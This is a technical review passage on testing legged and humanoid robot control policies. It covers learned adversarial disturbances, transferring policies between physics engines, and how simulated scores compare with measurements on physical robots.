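Random pushes can miss a weakness if a fall requires several small pushes at the right moments. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained a second neural network, the adversary, to find such sequences. The adversary chooses each disturbance using information about the robot's state. It loses a point for every step that the robot stays up, and earns smaller rewards for tilting it, shaking it and overloading its motors. A further penalty keeps the disturbances smooth, because without it the adversary switched between extremes, which real errors rarely do.

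Their first target was a simple policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, walking on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second in simulation. They limited pushes to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis and tried four standard tests: a constant random push, changing random pushes, maximum pushes in random directions, and a short impact. None of these caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the adversary made the robot fall every time.

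People were little better than the standard tests at making the simulated robot fall. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple it, using joysticks to push it and change its commands, and only three succeeded. The quickest of them took 4.0 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for an adversary with similarly limited information and reaction speed.

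The second target was a much stronger policy, which a winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition held underground. Here the adversary could alter the speed commands and falsify the robot's estimate of its own orientation. Orientation errors of up to 3 degrees toppled the robot in simulation. The same attack worked on the physical robot, though the researchers stopped the robot before it hit the ground. With errors of at most 2 degrees, the robot stayed up in both settings. Estimation errors can reach almost 3 degrees during ordinary indoor walking, so the attack used errors of a realistic size, but ordinary errors don't occur in the most harmful order.

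Shi and colleagues also trained an adversary to minimize the walking policy's reward. It made the robot follow commands badly and strain its motors, but not fall. They explain that a fall yields a reward of zero, while bad walking brings penalties. In this case, the disturbance that reduced the return most was different from the one that endangered the robot.

Shi and colleagues made the competition policy more resistant to attacks by continuing its training with a 5% chance of meeting the adversary in place of random disturbances. Newly trained adversaries then failed to topple it, even with errors of up to 5 degrees, and the policy's average speed error changed by less than 0.01 metres per second. Random pushes during training made another policy more robust but didn't protect it from a learned attack.

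Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, made a similar comparison on the Unitree G1. They gave the random and the learned disturbances the same size limits, so only the choice and timing of the disturbances differed. The success rates in simulation were:

| Disturbances during training | Random disturbances in testing | Learned attacks in testing |
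|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 0% |
| Random | 94.4% | 0% |
| Learned attacks | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The next tests, on a physical G1, consisted of 20 trials on each of five terrains. The policy trained with random disturbances succeeded in 45% of trials on stairs and 80% on grass, while the policy trained with learned attacks succeeded in 85% and 95%. Training with the attacks therefore helped. But a policy that always failed under attack could still cross most of the terrain, so a worst-case success rate of 0% is a very poor estimate of how often a robot will succeed in ordinary use. Scores under adversarial attack have also agreed poorly with how policies rank on a physical robot.

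Controllers without neural networks can also fail under attack. Shi and colleagues toppled a simulated Unitree A1 robot under model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short time ahead and needs no trained policy.

### A learned policy against a planner

Akki and Chen (2025), in *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning Based Control*, compared the two approaches on a simulated Unitree Go1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot. One controller was a policy they trained with PPO for a million steps, and the other was a planner that tries out sequences of commands in MuJoCo and picks the best. Both walked in a straight line at about 0.5 metres per second, so the basic task hardly distinguished them.

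Akki and Chen first pushed the robot with a force of 150 newtons for 0.2 seconds. With the learned policy, the robot strayed less from its path after a forward push and settled about 0.25 seconds sooner. After a backward push, it took 0.3 seconds longer to settle, and its body nearly touched the ground. After a sideways push, it again recovered faster, by 0.33 seconds.

They then increased the force until the robot's torso touched the ground. These are the limits for each direction:

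| Direction of push | Learned policy | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 520 N | 260 N |
| Backward | 950 N | 330 N |
| One side | 210 N | 290 N |
| Other side | 250 N | 340 N |

The learned policy tolerated much stronger pushes along its path than the planner did, but weaker ones from the side. Akki and Chen attribute this partly to the policy's heavy reliance on the knee joints, while the planner spread the effort across all the leg joints. The planner could also get up and continue after its torso had touched the ground, whereas the learned policy struggled to do so. A single robustness score would hide these differences, and which controller scored higher would depend on how much weight each push direction received.

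The learned policy also used less energy. Its cost of transport (energy divided by weight and distance) was 1.77, against 2.99 for the planner. It covered less distance on slippery and uneven ground than on its training surface. Akki and Chen report those terrain tests only for the learned policy, so the results don't show that the planner would have done better.

The comparison covers one trained policy and one planning method. The planner also had an advantage it wouldn't have on hardware, because it made its predictions with the same physics engine that simulated the robot.

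### Who chooses the disturbance

More recent tests on humanoids show how much results depend on the tester's choices. *HuMBLE* (2026) applied 0.2-second pushes while a robot stood, walked forward or stepped sideways. During forward walking, the robot withstood stronger pushes along its path than from the side, so testing only one direction would have been misleading. *SOLO* (2026) used 100 runs on each terrain at nearly the maximum difficulty, with pushes and sensor noise switched off. This makes the effect of the terrain easier to see, but a good result doesn't show that the robot could withstand a push on stairs.

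Other researchers disturb the commands instead. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), a two-legged robot had to walk at 0.5 metres per second while its speed commands varied at random. Without adversarial training, its success rate fell to 12% at the highest noise level. *AGILE* (2026) combines random runs with fixed command scripts that are the same for every policy, because failures that appear under controlled conditions can go unnoticed in random runs alone.

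Training with disturbances doesn't guarantee better results in a different test. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tested policies for the humanoid TOCABI with unfamiliar motor behaviour, soft ground and modified feet. One baseline trained with explicit perturbations did worse than ordinary domain randomization. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between training and testing, caused by inconsistent use of the perturbations.

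Tests on hardware avoid the simulator's errors, but they are hard to standardize. *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (2023) criticizes the usual push tests as hard to repeat, sometimes unfair, and often unrealistic in the forces they apply. In a test reported in *Booster Lab* (2026), a 10-kilogram ball released from 1.3 metres struck a humanoid, which recovered without falling. A ball that drops this far reaches about 5 metres per second and has a momentum of about 50 newton-seconds, which matches the paper's upper estimate of the impulse. A hit at another point, or at another moment in the robot's stride, might have had a different effect.

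Most stress tests still run in the physics engine used to train the policy, so they share its errors. If simulated feet grip the floor too well, this raises the policy's normal score and also helps it recover from pushes. For example, Akki and Chen's limit for backward pushes, 950 newtons, is about eight times the robot's weight. With a friction coefficient of 1, a level floor could resist only about 118 newtons of that push while supporting the robot's weight, and the rest would accelerate the robot backwards. The MuJoCo result might be right, but more push tests in MuJoCo can't confirm it.

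## Running the same policy in a second physics engine

In sim-to-sim transfer, roboticists train a policy in one engine and run it unchanged in another. If MuJoCo overestimates how well a pushed robot's feet grip the floor, running the policy in an engine that computes contact differently might reveal the error. The test is cheap and can't break a robot. It bears on claim (c), that control carries over to other physics, although the second engine is also only an approximation of reality.

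Engines can differ a lot in how they treat the same body. Yu, Liu and Turk (2018), in *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization*, describe three differences between MuJoCo and DART, an open-source engine for robotics and animation:

- **Contacts.** DART looks for forces that leave no overlap between the foot and the floor at the next step. MuJoCo lets the foot sink in slightly and pushes back harder the deeper it goes.
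- **Joint limits.** DART tries to enforce them exactly, while MuJoCo lets a joint overshoot a little.
- **Rotor inertia.** MuJoCo can add extra inertia at each joint, a setting called armature, which helps to keep the simulation stable. Yu and colleagues' DART models had no such term.

Researchers started Hopper in the same state in both engines and sent it the same random commands. The torso and foot soon had clearly different positions and speeds in the two engines. This doesn't mean that a policy would fail, because a policy with feedback can correct some of the difference, and small differences can grow quickly even within one engine. Comparing the returns that a policy earns in each engine is more useful. The bound on the gap between simulated and real returns also applies to the gap between two engines, where researchers can measure the one-step difference directly.

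### Matching the engines

A lower return in the second engine can have many causes, so the tester first has to make everything except the physics as similar as possible:

1. Build the same robot in both engines, with equal masses, inertias, joint limits and motor strengths.
2. Use the same motor controller and gains, and run the policy at the same rate.
3. Supply the sensed values in the same order and units.
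4. Keep the reward formula and termination rules from the training engine.
5. Freeze the policy, run many episodes in each engine, and compare returns, falls and tracking errors.

Several mismatches can look like exploitation:

| Mismatch | Possible effect | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Joint inertia | Light joints shake or accelerate too fast | Set the value explicitly in both engines |
| Motor mode | The same command produces a different force | Move a single joint in both engines and compare |
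| Time step or solver settings | Forces overshoot, or contacts become too soft | Halve the time step and rerun |
| Order or scale of sensed values | The knee angle arrives in place of the hip angle | Process the same recorded states in both |
| Delay | Commands take effect too late | Count the steps between command and motion |

Swapped sensor values could make an excellent policy fall immediately, even though they have nothing to do with physics. A tester who didn't check for them might conclude that the policy had exploited the first engine.

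It also helps to run a policy that should work in the second engine, as a check on that engine's model of the robot. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) used a separate MuJoCo model of the four-legged ANYmal D to test policies trained inside learned simulators, which are neural networks that predict the robot's next state. A rule fixed in advance required an already released policy to walk in the MuJoCo model, and it did. All the policies from simulators that the project had trained from scratch fell or stood still, and the released policy's success makes it less likely that a broken MuJoCo model caused those failures. Ranking the simulators by their accuracy one and eight steps ahead partly reversed the order of how well their policies walked, so measuring one-step error doesn't replace running the policy.

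### Failures caused by settings

An inaccurate motor model alone can make a robot collapse. Yu and colleagues trained a quadruped policy in Bullet with a simplified relation between motor current and torque, then tested it in the same engine with a more accurate one. The robot tended to sink to the ground, even though the policy had trained with randomized physical settings.

Rotor inertia caused a similar problem in *SKooP* (D'Elia, Zhan and colleagues, 2026). *SKooP* trained a quadruped to stand and move on its hind legs in Isaac Gym, using the engine's default rotor inertia of zero. The robot failed in MuJoCo with the same value, but none of the reported MuJoCo runs failed with a rotor inertia of 0.002 or 0.005 kg m². Copying a parameter value from one engine to another therefore doesn't guarantee the same behaviour.

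The repaired test still showed a difference in control that counting only falls would not have revealed. Errors in forward and sideways speed were similar in the two engines, but the mean squared error in turning speed was 0.15 to 0.28 in Isaac Gym and 0.29 to 0.60 in MuJoCo.

Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong (2026), in *Around the World*, trained a policy in Isaac Gym for MiNI-Q, a 270-gram quadruped. Its legs can rotate all the way around, so it can walk either way up. They tested the policy in MuJoCo and Isaac Lab before putting it on the robot.

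The researchers first measured how a real leg responded to commands and fitted a motor model to the measurements, which they then used in all three engines. The fit reduced the error in simulated joint angles from about 0.49 radians to less than 0.03. They also ran the same recorded body states through the code that prepares the sensed values in each engine. The results agreed to the limit of numerical precision, which ruled out errors in the order, scale and angle conventions of those values.

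The remaining comparison exposed a failure in Isaac Gym's effort mode, in which the controller calculates a torque and the engine applies it for a whole time step. In position mode, the controller sends a target angle and the engine's drive calculates the force. MiNI-Q's lower leg links weigh about 1 gram each. Isaac Gym held each torque for 2 milliseconds while its solver ran several iterations, and this interacted with contacts differently from MuJoCo's single 1-millisecond step.

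The robot's fitted motor settings show why such light parts are difficult to simulate. Rotor inertia can dominate the motion of a light leg even when the same value would hardly affect a heavy one. Suppose a lower link is a uniform 1-gram rod, 5 centimetres long. Its inertia about one end is about 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ kg m², while the fitted rotor inertia is 6.57 × 10⁻⁴ kg m², nearly 800 times as much. At the model's maximum torque, the rod alone would reach about 550 radians per second within 2 milliseconds, ignoring gravity and contact. With the rotor included, it would reach about 0.7 radians per second.

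Flores Alvarez and colleagues switched Isaac Gym to position mode, which also matched the commands the real motors accept. The robot walked with the final policy, and while it was upright, its speed typically differed from the commanded 0.15 metres per second by 0.037. They had found the artifact through the cross-engine test, before deployment. But they don't show that any policy earned extra reward from it, so it was a simulation error but not necessarily one that a policy exploited.

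### The standard benchmark bodies

Researchers seem to rarely freeze a policy with a high MuJoCo score on Hopper or HalfCheetah and run it in Bullet, Brax or PhysX. They often retrain an algorithm in another engine, but that tests the algorithm and not the policy.

The closest evidence comes from transfer in the other direction, into MuJoCo. Yu and colleagues rebuilt Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah in DART, trained policies there with PPO, and moved them to MuJoCo. Their new method learns a family of policies and searches for the one with the highest return in MuJoCo. They compared it with ordinary domain randomization and two methods that infer the body's physical settings. The policies from these other methods continued training on an equal amount of MuJoCo data, so not all the policies were frozen.

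On Hopper, none of the four methods transferred when training varied only two physical settings. With five or ten, the new method worked well, while the other three still failed. On Walker2d, ordinary domain randomization did about as well as the new method, but on HalfCheetah it did worse. The Walker2d and HalfCheetah tests also added delays of 8 and 50 milliseconds in MuJoCo, so their results reflect both the delay and the change of engine.

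Walker2d policies that differed only in their starting weights learned to hop on both legs, drag one leg or run normally, and some of these gaits were more robust to changes in the environment. To make the comparison fairer, Yu and colleagues rewarded symmetry and cut the ankle's maximum torque from 100 to 20. The transfer results therefore don't cover the gaits that the standard task would have produced.

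*Protective Policy Transfer* (2020) also moved these three bodies from DART to MuJoCo. It described the differences between the engines as a significant challenge, and it also varied masses or the bounciness of the ground. These studies show that some benchmark-style policies depend on the engine they trained in. Recht suspected in 2018 that high MuJoCo scores depend on MuJoCo, but these studies can't show how much they do. Measuring that would require moving high-scoring MuJoCo policies into another engine.

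### Four engines and 14 movements

Humanoid policies have had more extensive tests. In PolySim, Lei and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree G1 to imitate 14 movements in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim, Genesis or mixtures of them. They tested the policies in all three and in MuJoCo, which they did not use for training. Their software translated one description of the robot, its motors and its contacts into each engine's settings. They counted a run as a failure if the average distance between the robot's body parts and their targets exceeded 0.5 metres at any point.

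These are the success rates for policies trained without domain randomization, with one column for each test engine:

| Trained in | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32.1% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
| Isaac Sim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 60.0% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 100% | 12.1% |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 40.0% | 100% | 100% | 10.0% |

Training in all three engines gave a success rate of 56.4% in MuJoCo. Lei and colleagues call this a 52.8% improvement over Isaac Sim, but the rate rose from 3.6% to 56.4%, which is an increase of 52.8 percentage points and makes it almost 16 times as high.

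Training in all three engines raised MuJoCo success by only 6.4 points over training in Isaac Gym alone. The success rates are all consistent with 140 test runs, perhaps ten for each movement. If that is right, the three-engine policy succeeded nine more times than the Isaac Gym policy, a difference of about one standard error. Adding Genesis to Isaac Sim raised MuJoCo success from 3.6% to 10.0%, still below the rate for Genesis alone. So much of the three-engine result may have come from including Isaac Gym.

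Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both use PhysX, but policies transferred between them less successfully than between Isaac Sim and Genesis. Two programs built on the same engine can evidently behave quite differently. Differences in version, solver settings or motor drives might explain this, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

In a smaller test on one movement, policies trained with domain randomization in either Isaac program succeeded in 10% of MuJoCo runs, compared with 100% for the policy trained in all three engines. Varying friction and mass within one engine apparently didn't cover the differences between engines. Training in several engines one after another didn't help in MuJoCo either. Lei and colleagues attribute this to later training overwriting what the policy had learned in earlier engines.

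The proof that mixtures of engines beat single engines assumes that reality lies closer to the mixture. The simulator in the proof picks an engine at random at every step. If real motion is deterministic, the mixture's error in a given situation is the average of the engines' errors. A mixture can therefore have a smaller worst-case error only if the engines have their largest errors in different situations. Suppose one engine misplaces a foot by 10 millimetres on landing and 2 at push-off, and another does the reverse. An equal mixture has an error of 6 millimetres in both situations, less than either engine's worst error of 10. If both engines were off by 10 on landing, mixing them wouldn't reduce the worst-case error.

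### A two-way exchange

In *UniLab*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2026) found much smaller drops when they moved G1 policies between MuJoCo and MotrixSim, a newer engine. They trained one policy per task in each engine and ran each policy for 100 episodes in both. Success meant finishing an episode without early termination.

| Task | Trained in | Return there | Return in the other engine | Success there | Success in the other engine |
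|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | MotrixSim | 408.38 | 405.46 | 100% | 100% |
| Walking | MuJoCo | 354.41 | 354.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Dance | MotrixSim | 45.26 | 45.17 | 100% | 100% |
| Dance | MuJoCo | 45.36 | 45.34 | 100% | 100% |
| Shuttle run | MotrixSim | 45.80 | 42.28 | 100% | 92% |
| Shuttle run | MuJoCo | 32.64 | 31.95 | 97% | 91% |
| Wall flip | MotrixSim | 84.46 | 79.46 | 100% | 100% |
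| Wall flip | MuJoCo | 80.61 | 77.44 | 100% | 100% |

Only the two returns within a row are comparable, because the reward weights depended on the training engine and Jia and colleagues kept those weights when they moved a policy to the other engine. The walking policy that scored 408 is therefore not necessarily better than the one that scored 354.

Walking and dancing hardly changed, while the faster movements degraded more. The wall flip shows that a policy can lose accuracy even when its return is stable. The return fell by only 4% to 6%, and every episode still counted as a success, but the average error in joint position rose by 33% in one direction and 44% in the other.

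In PolySim, the G1 also had to imitate movements, and policies often failed completely after a change of engine. The two studies used different engines, movements, training methods and definitions of success, so their figures don't show which pair of engines is more alike. UniLab tested only one trained policy for each combination of task and engine, and another training run might transfer better or worse.

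Some testers deliberately leave the engines unmatched. Dai, Compton and colleagues (*Walk the PLANC*, 2026) trained a G1 to cross stepping stones in Isaac Lab, then tested it in a MuJoCo model with separately chosen dynamics, contacts and motor responses. During training, a simple walking model guided when and where the robot stepped. On the hardest stones in the training simulator, the full method succeeded in 97.2% of runs, compared with 94.1% without control of the body's vertical momentum and 87.9% with fixed step timing.

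In MuJoCo, the full method crossed a long course of stairs and stones. The robot drifted sideways without momentum control, and with fixed timing it placed its feet inaccurately and sometimes had both off the ground. Policies that had scored fairly well in the first engine therefore showed weaknesses in the second. But these observations come from images of the runs, without MuJoCo success rates, and because the test conditions in the two engines weren't matched, we can't tell which difference caused the problems.

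### What a failure proves

Once a tester has ruled out mistakes in the setup, a large drop in return shows that the policy depends on particulars of the first engine. The cause may be a simulator exploit or ordinary overfitting, where a policy is so closely adjusted to one set of contact forces that it fails under slightly different ones. The first engine may even be accurate and the second wrong.

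Testing policies trained in each engine in the other can help separate these explanations. If policies trained in engine A score 5,000 points there and 2,000 in engine B, and policies trained in B show the reverse, both sets look overfitted to their own engine. Suppose instead that B's policies score 5,000 in both engines, while A's score 8,000 in A and 2,000 in B. The best score in A is then 3,000 points higher than any policy has reached in B, and the policies that achieve it do badly in B.

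That would be a reason to look for an exploit, but A's floor might just have better grip. The tester would have to find where the extra reward comes from, for example by checking whether the body gains energy from collisions. The tester could also halve A's time step. If most of the extra speed disappeared, it probably came from numerical error, since real motion doesn't depend on a simulator's time step.

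Claims about training methods also need to be checked by repeating the training in the first engine. *PhySA* (2026) found no significant smoothness gain in a second engine, but repeat runs in the first engine hadn't reproduced the original large gain either. Retraining in a second engine tests whether the method works there, which is different from testing whether a finished policy still works when moved to that engine.

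### What agreement proves

A policy that scores well in two engines probably doesn't rely on a bug that only one of them has, but it may still rely on assumptions that engines often share. Many treat the robot's parts as perfectly rigid and use simple rules for friction. Testers also tend to give both engines the same robot description and motor model, which makes the two simulations easier to compare but copies any mistakes in the description into both.

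Suppose that 60 of 100 high-scoring policies would work on a robot, 20 depend on an error found only in the first engine, and 20 depend on an error that both engines share. Suppose also that the test in the second engine passes 90% of the working policies, 10% of those that depend on the first engine's error, and 90% of those that depend on the shared error. Then 74 policies pass, and 54 of them (73%) would work on a robot, up from 60% before the test. The test removes 18 of the 20 policies that depend on the first engine's error but only 2 of the 20 that depend on the shared error.

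The second engine also becomes a less independent check once people use it to choose policies. An engineer who tries 100 policies in MuJoCo and keeps the best one is partly selecting for policies that benefit from MuJoCo's errors, even if all the training took place in Isaac Gym. A third engine could provide a new check, but it wouldn't reveal errors that all three share.

MiNI-Q shows that agreement between physics engines does not rule out failures on hardware. After the cross-engine checks, Flores Alvarez and colleagues released the real robot from heights of 20 to 30 centimetres, and it resumed walking in 24 of 30 trials. The causes of the six failures included motors that shut off because of excess current, a drive belt that slipped by a tooth, and a battery contact that came loose, which more accurate contact forces alone would not have predicted.

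## Simulated scores compared with measurements on robots

Only tests on a physical robot can check claim (c), that control carries over to other physics, without any risk of sharing the simulator's mistakes. But most robot trials test a single, already selected policy. If it walks, that shows little about the simulated score, because a rejected policy with a lower score might have walked better. To find out whether higher scores go with better control on hardware, researchers have to test several policies on the robot, including some they would normally discard.

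### What a direct test needs

The tester scores each policy in simulation and on the robot, using the same task and the same formula, and then compares the two orders. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n\,(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of policies and $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s rank in simulation and its rank on the robot. Suppose that of five policies, the top two swap places on the robot and so do the bottom two. Four policies then each differ by one rank, the squared differences sum to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

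With only five policies, chance can produce almost any rank correlation. Two random orders of five have a correlation of −0.3 or lower about a third of the time, and they match perfectly one time in 120.

Noise in the robot measurements lowers the correlation between simulated and real scores, as simulator errors do. If a policy succeeds in about half of its runs, a success rate measured over 20 runs has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. If the true success rates also have a standard deviation of 11 points across policies, even a perfect simulator's scores would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the measured rates.

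HalfCheetah and the other Gym bodies have no standard physical counterparts, so the evidence comes from other robots. Raffin and colleagues tested this directly with a quadruped, though they compared only two methods. The methods' ranking reversed on the robot because SAC's speed fell from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04.

### Eighteen checkpoints of one humanoid controller

Khor and Weng ran the most direct test on a walking robot. They trained a Unitree G1 policy in Isaac Gym with the manufacturer's public code, using two random seeds, and saved checkpoints (copies of the policy at different points in training). They then tested 13 checkpoints without disturbances and another five with disturbances, running each one both in MuJoCo and on the robot.

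The robot stepped in place in the undisturbed test and crossed foam pads, baseballs and frisbees in the disturbed one. The MuJoCo version of the disturbed test replaced these objects with random forces of up to 20 newtons on the ankles and feet.

Khor and Weng scored the robot with a shortened version of the training reward, which they called the performance reward. They dropped the terms for the pelvis's position and linear speed because the robot has no sensor that measures these directly. The remaining terms rewarded an upright torso and staying up, and penalized fast torso rotation, extreme joint positions, fast joint movement and large hip angles. They also used a stability reward, which kept only the two torso terms. They repeated the tests on the real robot until the confidence interval around each average was narrow, in some cases within 3% of the average.

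These are the rank correlations with the real order:

| Test | Simulated measure | Correlation with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed, 13 policies | Training reward in Isaac Gym | negative |
| Undisturbed, 13 policies | Performance reward in MuJoCo | below 0.25 |
| Undisturbed, 13 policies | Performance reward in MuJoCo under a trained adversary | below 0.25 |
| Disturbed, 5 policies | Performance reward in MuJoCo with random forces | 1.0 |
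| Disturbed, 5 policies | Stability reward in MuJoCo with random forces | −0.3 |

The first row suggests that training reward is a poor guide for choosing a checkpoint, though that reward came from a different engine and included terms that the real score left out, so it partly measured something else. The second row is a fairer comparison because both scores use the same task and formula, and the agreement was still weak.

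Thirteen policies are too few to show how weak the correlation is. Two random rankings of 13 policies have a correlation of at least 0.25, positive or negative, about 40% of the time, and an observed correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.7. All the checkpoints also came from after the period of training when returns rise steeply, and the resulting narrow range of scores probably lowered the correlation.

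The two disturbed results come from the same five policies, so the difference must come from the reward formula. The performance reward includes joint positions and speeds, which depend fairly directly on the policy's commands. The stability reward depends on how the torso responds to loose ground, which the simulation replaced with random forces. In recordings of one policy's hip joint, those forces produced larger and less regular motion than the real obstacles did. This may be why the simulated and real stability scores did not match, though with only five policies, −0.3 could also be due to chance.

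None of these tests measured distance covered either, which is what a locomotion benchmark mostly rewards. The study is evidence that the simulated score is a poor guide for choosing among finished checkpoints of one controller, but it can't show how a Hopper's return relates to how well it hops.

### Scoring a policy by its worst case

Khor and Weng proposed a different simulated score that might predict the real order better. It starts from the rewards a policy collects in simulation, then asks how low the average could go if the robot spent its time in a somewhat different mix of states:

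$$\min_{\rho}\; \sum_s \psi(s)\,\rho(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s \frac{\rho(s)^2}{q(s)} - 1 \le k$$

Here $\psi(s)$ is the reward in state $s$, $q(s)$ is the share of time the policy spends there in simulation, and $\rho(s)$ is the altered share. The altered shares can't be negative and must add up to 1, and the constant $k$ limits how far they may differ from the simulated shares. The score is the average reward in simulation minus $\sqrt{k}$ times the reward's standard deviation, unless $k$ is so large that some altered shares reach zero, so variation in reward across states lowers the score.

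Suppose policy A earns 1 point on 95% of its steps and nothing on the rest, while policy B earns 0.9 points on every step. A has the higher average, 0.95 against 0.90. With $k = 2.5$, A's worst case is 0.95 − 1.58 × 0.218 = 0.61, while B's stays at 0.90. B is a reasonable choice for anyone who suspects that a robot that occasionally stumbles in simulation will stumble more often on a real floor.

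In the undisturbed test, the worst-case score raised the rank correlation to 0.55 at the best setting, $k = 2.5$. In the disturbed test with the stability reward, it raised the correlation from −0.3 to as much as 0.9 when applied to the simulation with random forces, and to 0.3 when applied to the simulation without random forces.

However, finding the best $k$ requires ranking the policies on the robot, which the method is supposed to avoid. Random orderings of 13 policies reach a correlation of 0.55, positive or negative, about 5% of the time, and more often when the best of several settings is picked. A fair test would choose $k$ using one set of policies and apply it to another.

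Khor and Weng also give a theorem that the worst-case score ranks policies at least as reliably as the plain simulated average, whatever the value of $k$, but the proof has two errors. They first claim that the altered mix can't make the reward more variable. In the example, A's worst case raises the share of zero-reward steps from 5% to 39%, which makes the variance five times as large. They then treat a smaller upper limit on the error as a smaller error. The theorem's conclusion also fails in the same example. If the simulator were perfectly accurate, A would be the better policy, so the plain average would rank the two correctly and the worst-case score would reverse them. The method may still be useful, but the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

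### Evolved controllers on a wheeled robot

Researchers in evolutionary robotics, who develop controllers by repeated mutation and selection, compared simulated and real behaviour long before the Gym benchmarks existed, and called the difference the reality gap. Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that programs that worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones.

In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested how much this depended on noise in the simulator. Their robot was the Khepera, a two-wheeled cylinder 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. They built the simulator from measurements of the robot's motors and sensors, then evolved small neural networks to avoid obstacles or drive toward a lamp. The simulated noise was zero, equal to the noise they had measured, or twice that amount, with five evolutionary runs for each noise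 level and task. They then scored each controller out of 10 for how well it behaved in simulation and for how closely the robot reproduced that behaviour:

| Task | Simulated noise | Behaviour in simulation | Match with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | none | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Avoiding obstacles | as measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | doubled | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Seeking light | none | 6.4 | 5.6 |
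| Seeking light | as measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Seeking light | doubled | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Simulations with realistic noise matched the real robot best on both tasks. The individual failures are more instructive than the averages, which rest on the researchers' own judgement of five controllers each. In simulation, one controller that evolved without noise always turned by exactly 90 degrees and circled the arena forever, which earned a high score. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off this circuit. It then ran into things because the network ignored the sensors on one side.

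Too much simulated noise caused a stranger failure, in which a controller came to depend on the noise. One light-seeking controller scored 7 for its behaviour in simulation but only 2 for how closely the robot's behaviour matched it. When it faced the lamp, both light readings were just below the level that would drive the wheels forward, and it relied on the exaggerated noise to push them above that level. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered on the spot. Adding randomness to a simulator, as domain randomization does, can therefore give a policy something new to exploit.

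Jakobi and colleagues point out that the Khepera is probably much easier to simulate than most robots. It has no legs, and its wheels stay on the floor.

### A map of every gait

*Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) later showed almost the whole reality gap for a small quadruped. The robot's eight motors followed sine waves, much like Raffin and colleagues' oscillators, and only two adjustable numbers controlled the whole gait. The score was the distance covered in ten seconds.

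The researchers first evolved the gait's two parameters in the Bullet engine, then ran the winning gaits on the robot. The winners from ten runs travelled an average of 1,294 millimetres in simulation and 411 on the floor, with standard deviations of 55 and 425 millimetres. So the ten gaits performed almost equally well in simulation, but some were far better than others on the robot. A smooth, fixed rhythm evidently doesn't guarantee that a gait will transfer from simulation to the robot.

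Because only two numbers varied, Mouret and colleagues could test gaits across the whole range, running 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in simulation. The map of simulated scores had four main peaks, while the map of real scores seemed to have only one important peak. The high-scoring regions overlapped in one small zone. Elsewhere, including a corner with some of the highest simulated scores, the robot barely moved. Mouret and colleagues attribute the mismatch to contact models that can't reproduce slipping accurately, and to gaits that spend much of their time off balance, when small errors grow.

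The overlap still contained many gaits that covered more than 900 millimetres both in simulation and in reality, about as good as hand-tuned gaits. The simulator was accurate for gaits in the overlap, but optimizing only simulated distance did not restrict the search to them.

Their remedy, the transferability approach, treats the simulated score and the accuracy of the simulation as two objectives that may conflict:

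$$\text{maximize} \quad \big(F(x),\; \hat T(x)\big)$$

$F(x)$ is the distance that gait $x$ covers in simulation. $\hat T(x)$ is an estimate of how closely the robot's path would match the simulated one. The search keeps every gait that no other gait beats on both counts, and works as follows:

1. Run a few gaits on the robot and measure how far each real path departs from the simulated one.
2. Predict the match for untested gaits from three features of their simulated motion: distance, average body height and final heading.
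3. Evolve a population of 40 gaits toward high values of both objectives.
4. Every 20 generations, run the gait that differs most from the others on the robot, and update the predictions.
5. After 200 generations, pick the gait with the longest simulated distance among those whose predicted match is good enough.

Predicting whether a simulation is wrong can be easier than correcting it. For example, in many engines a robot sometimes leaps implausibly high after hitting the ground, and a limit on body height is enough to detect such gaits.

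With about ten trials on the robot, this approach found gaits that covered nearly the same distance in simulation and on the robot. They went significantly further on the real floor than gaits from any of the alternatives, including 20 trials of evolution directly on the robot, and simulation followed by local tuning on the robot. They weren't the best possible gaits, since the longest distance on either map was about 1,500 millimetres. Mouret and colleagues accepted a lower simulated score in return for one that closely matched the result on the robot. It is less clear whether this works for a neural network with thousands of weights, because ten trials cover far less of the possible behaviour.

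### Nine navigation models and a slippery wall

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) scored the simulator itself in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. Their sim-vs-real correlation coefficient pairs each model's simulated result with its real result and measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line. A simulator can be unrealistic in many ways and still have a high coefficient, as long as models that perform better in simulation also perform better in reality.

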